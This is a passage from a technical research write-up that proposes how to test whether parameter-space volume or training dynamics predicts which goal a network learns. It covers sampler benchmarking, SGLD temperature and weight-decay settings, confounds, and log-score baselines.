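Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark for LLC estimation from deep linear networks, whose true LLCs are known from theory. It can generate solutions with different degrees of degeneracy within the same network, in models with up to about 100 million weights. Of the five samplers they compared, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, performed best. An experimenter should first run the chosen sampler on this benchmark, using networks of similar size to those in the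 experiment and the same sampler settings.

A sampler needs to pass the benchmark, but that isn't enough, because the benchmark only checks whether it correctly measures the neighborhood of one solution. The volume forecast needs the total shares of two goals, which may lie far apart. A task whose two goals are exact mirror images, much like the red and green cues in the earlier maze experiments, would directly test whether a sampler can measure those shares. Each goal must hold the same volume, so a sampler that assigns 90% of the volume to one of them is stuck or biased.

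### Temperature, weight decay and sample size

SGLD on the full dataset avoids the earlier confounding of learning rate and temperature, because the experimenter sets the temperature T directly and can change the learning rate η while holding T and the total training time fixed. If the goals change, temperature is not the cause, though discretization error could be if η is large.

Weight decay acts like a prior. According to *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), SGLD samples from a posterior in which each weight's prior variance is the temperature divided by the weight decay. Raising the temperature therefore widens the prior as well as weakening the data's influence. To keep the prior fixed, the experimenter must raise the weight decay by the same factor. If SGD behaves like such a sampler, doubling its learning rate at a fixed batch size also requires doubling the weight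 decay.

Lee's settings show how far a run can be from the intended posterior. Lee used a temperature of 0.00003 and a weight decay of 0.001, which together imply a prior variance of 0.03, or a standard deviation of about 0.17. With 5,108 training examples, the ordinary posterior has a temperature of 1/5,108, about 6.5 times higher than Lee's. If the networks reached equilibrium, which Lee does not assume, each example would count as if it appeared 6.5 times. A volume forecast for these networks must use the prior and temperature implied by the settings, not default values.

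AdamW is a poor choice for this comparison. It shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss, and it sets a separate step size for each weight, so its weight decay doesn't correspond to a prior in this simple way.

Experimenters can also accidentally change the number of training steps when they change the number of examples, if they fix the number of passes through the data. With batches of 100, ten passes through 10,000 examples take 1,000 steps, but ten passes through 100,000 examples take 10,000. Training on each dataset size for both 1,000 and 10,000 steps would separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of the number of steps.

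### Results that would count against each account

The clearest evidence against the degeneracy account would be a volume forecast from a validated sampler that scores at least 6.9 nats worse than the dynamics forecast. The account would also lose support if the starting weights still predicted each run's goal long after the training loss had leveled off, or if further training changed the proportions of goals among posterior samples.

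The dynamics account would be hard to defend if each goal kept appearing at the frequency given by its volume share when the experimenter changed the learning rate, data order and stopping time but held the temperature and prior fixed. The evidence against it would be stronger still if a network's starting weights didn't predict which goal it learned, or if networks kept switching goals during training, with equal numbers of switches in each direction.

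Comparing the two forecasts only with each other can hide the fact that both are wrong. Suppose the volume forecast gives each run a 90% chance of learning the proxy, the dynamics forecast gives 50%, and only 10 of 100 runs learn it. The dynamics forecast scores 139 nats better than the volume forecast, but it is still badly wrong. A baseline that uses neither theory would reveal this. It starts at 50% and predicts each new run from the results so far, using the proportion (proxy runs + 1)/(all runs + 2). Here it scores 34 nats better than the dynamics forecast. If 50 of the 100 runs had learned the proxy, as the dynamics forecast predicts, the baseline would have scored about 2 nats worse. A much better score for the baseline than for either forecast would therefore be evidence against both.

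Defenders of either hypothesis could still blame a failed prediction on the particular prior or dynamics model used. To limit this, each side can register several versions in advance and average the probabilities they assign to the whole set of results. With three versions, the average's log score is at most 1.1 nats below that of the best version, so neither side has much reason to add a fourth after seeing the results.

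One task would not show how far the result extends. Mingard and colleagues' argument for volume is strongest when the volumes differ enormously, so the protocol should include tasks where the goals' shares of volume are lopsided and tasks where they are nearly even. Lopsided cases need few runs. If the volume forecast favors one goal by a million to one, a single run that learns the other goal lowers the forecast's log score by 13.8 nats. When the shares are near 50%, the test could take hundreds of runs, and a modest sampling error could erase the difference between the forecasts.
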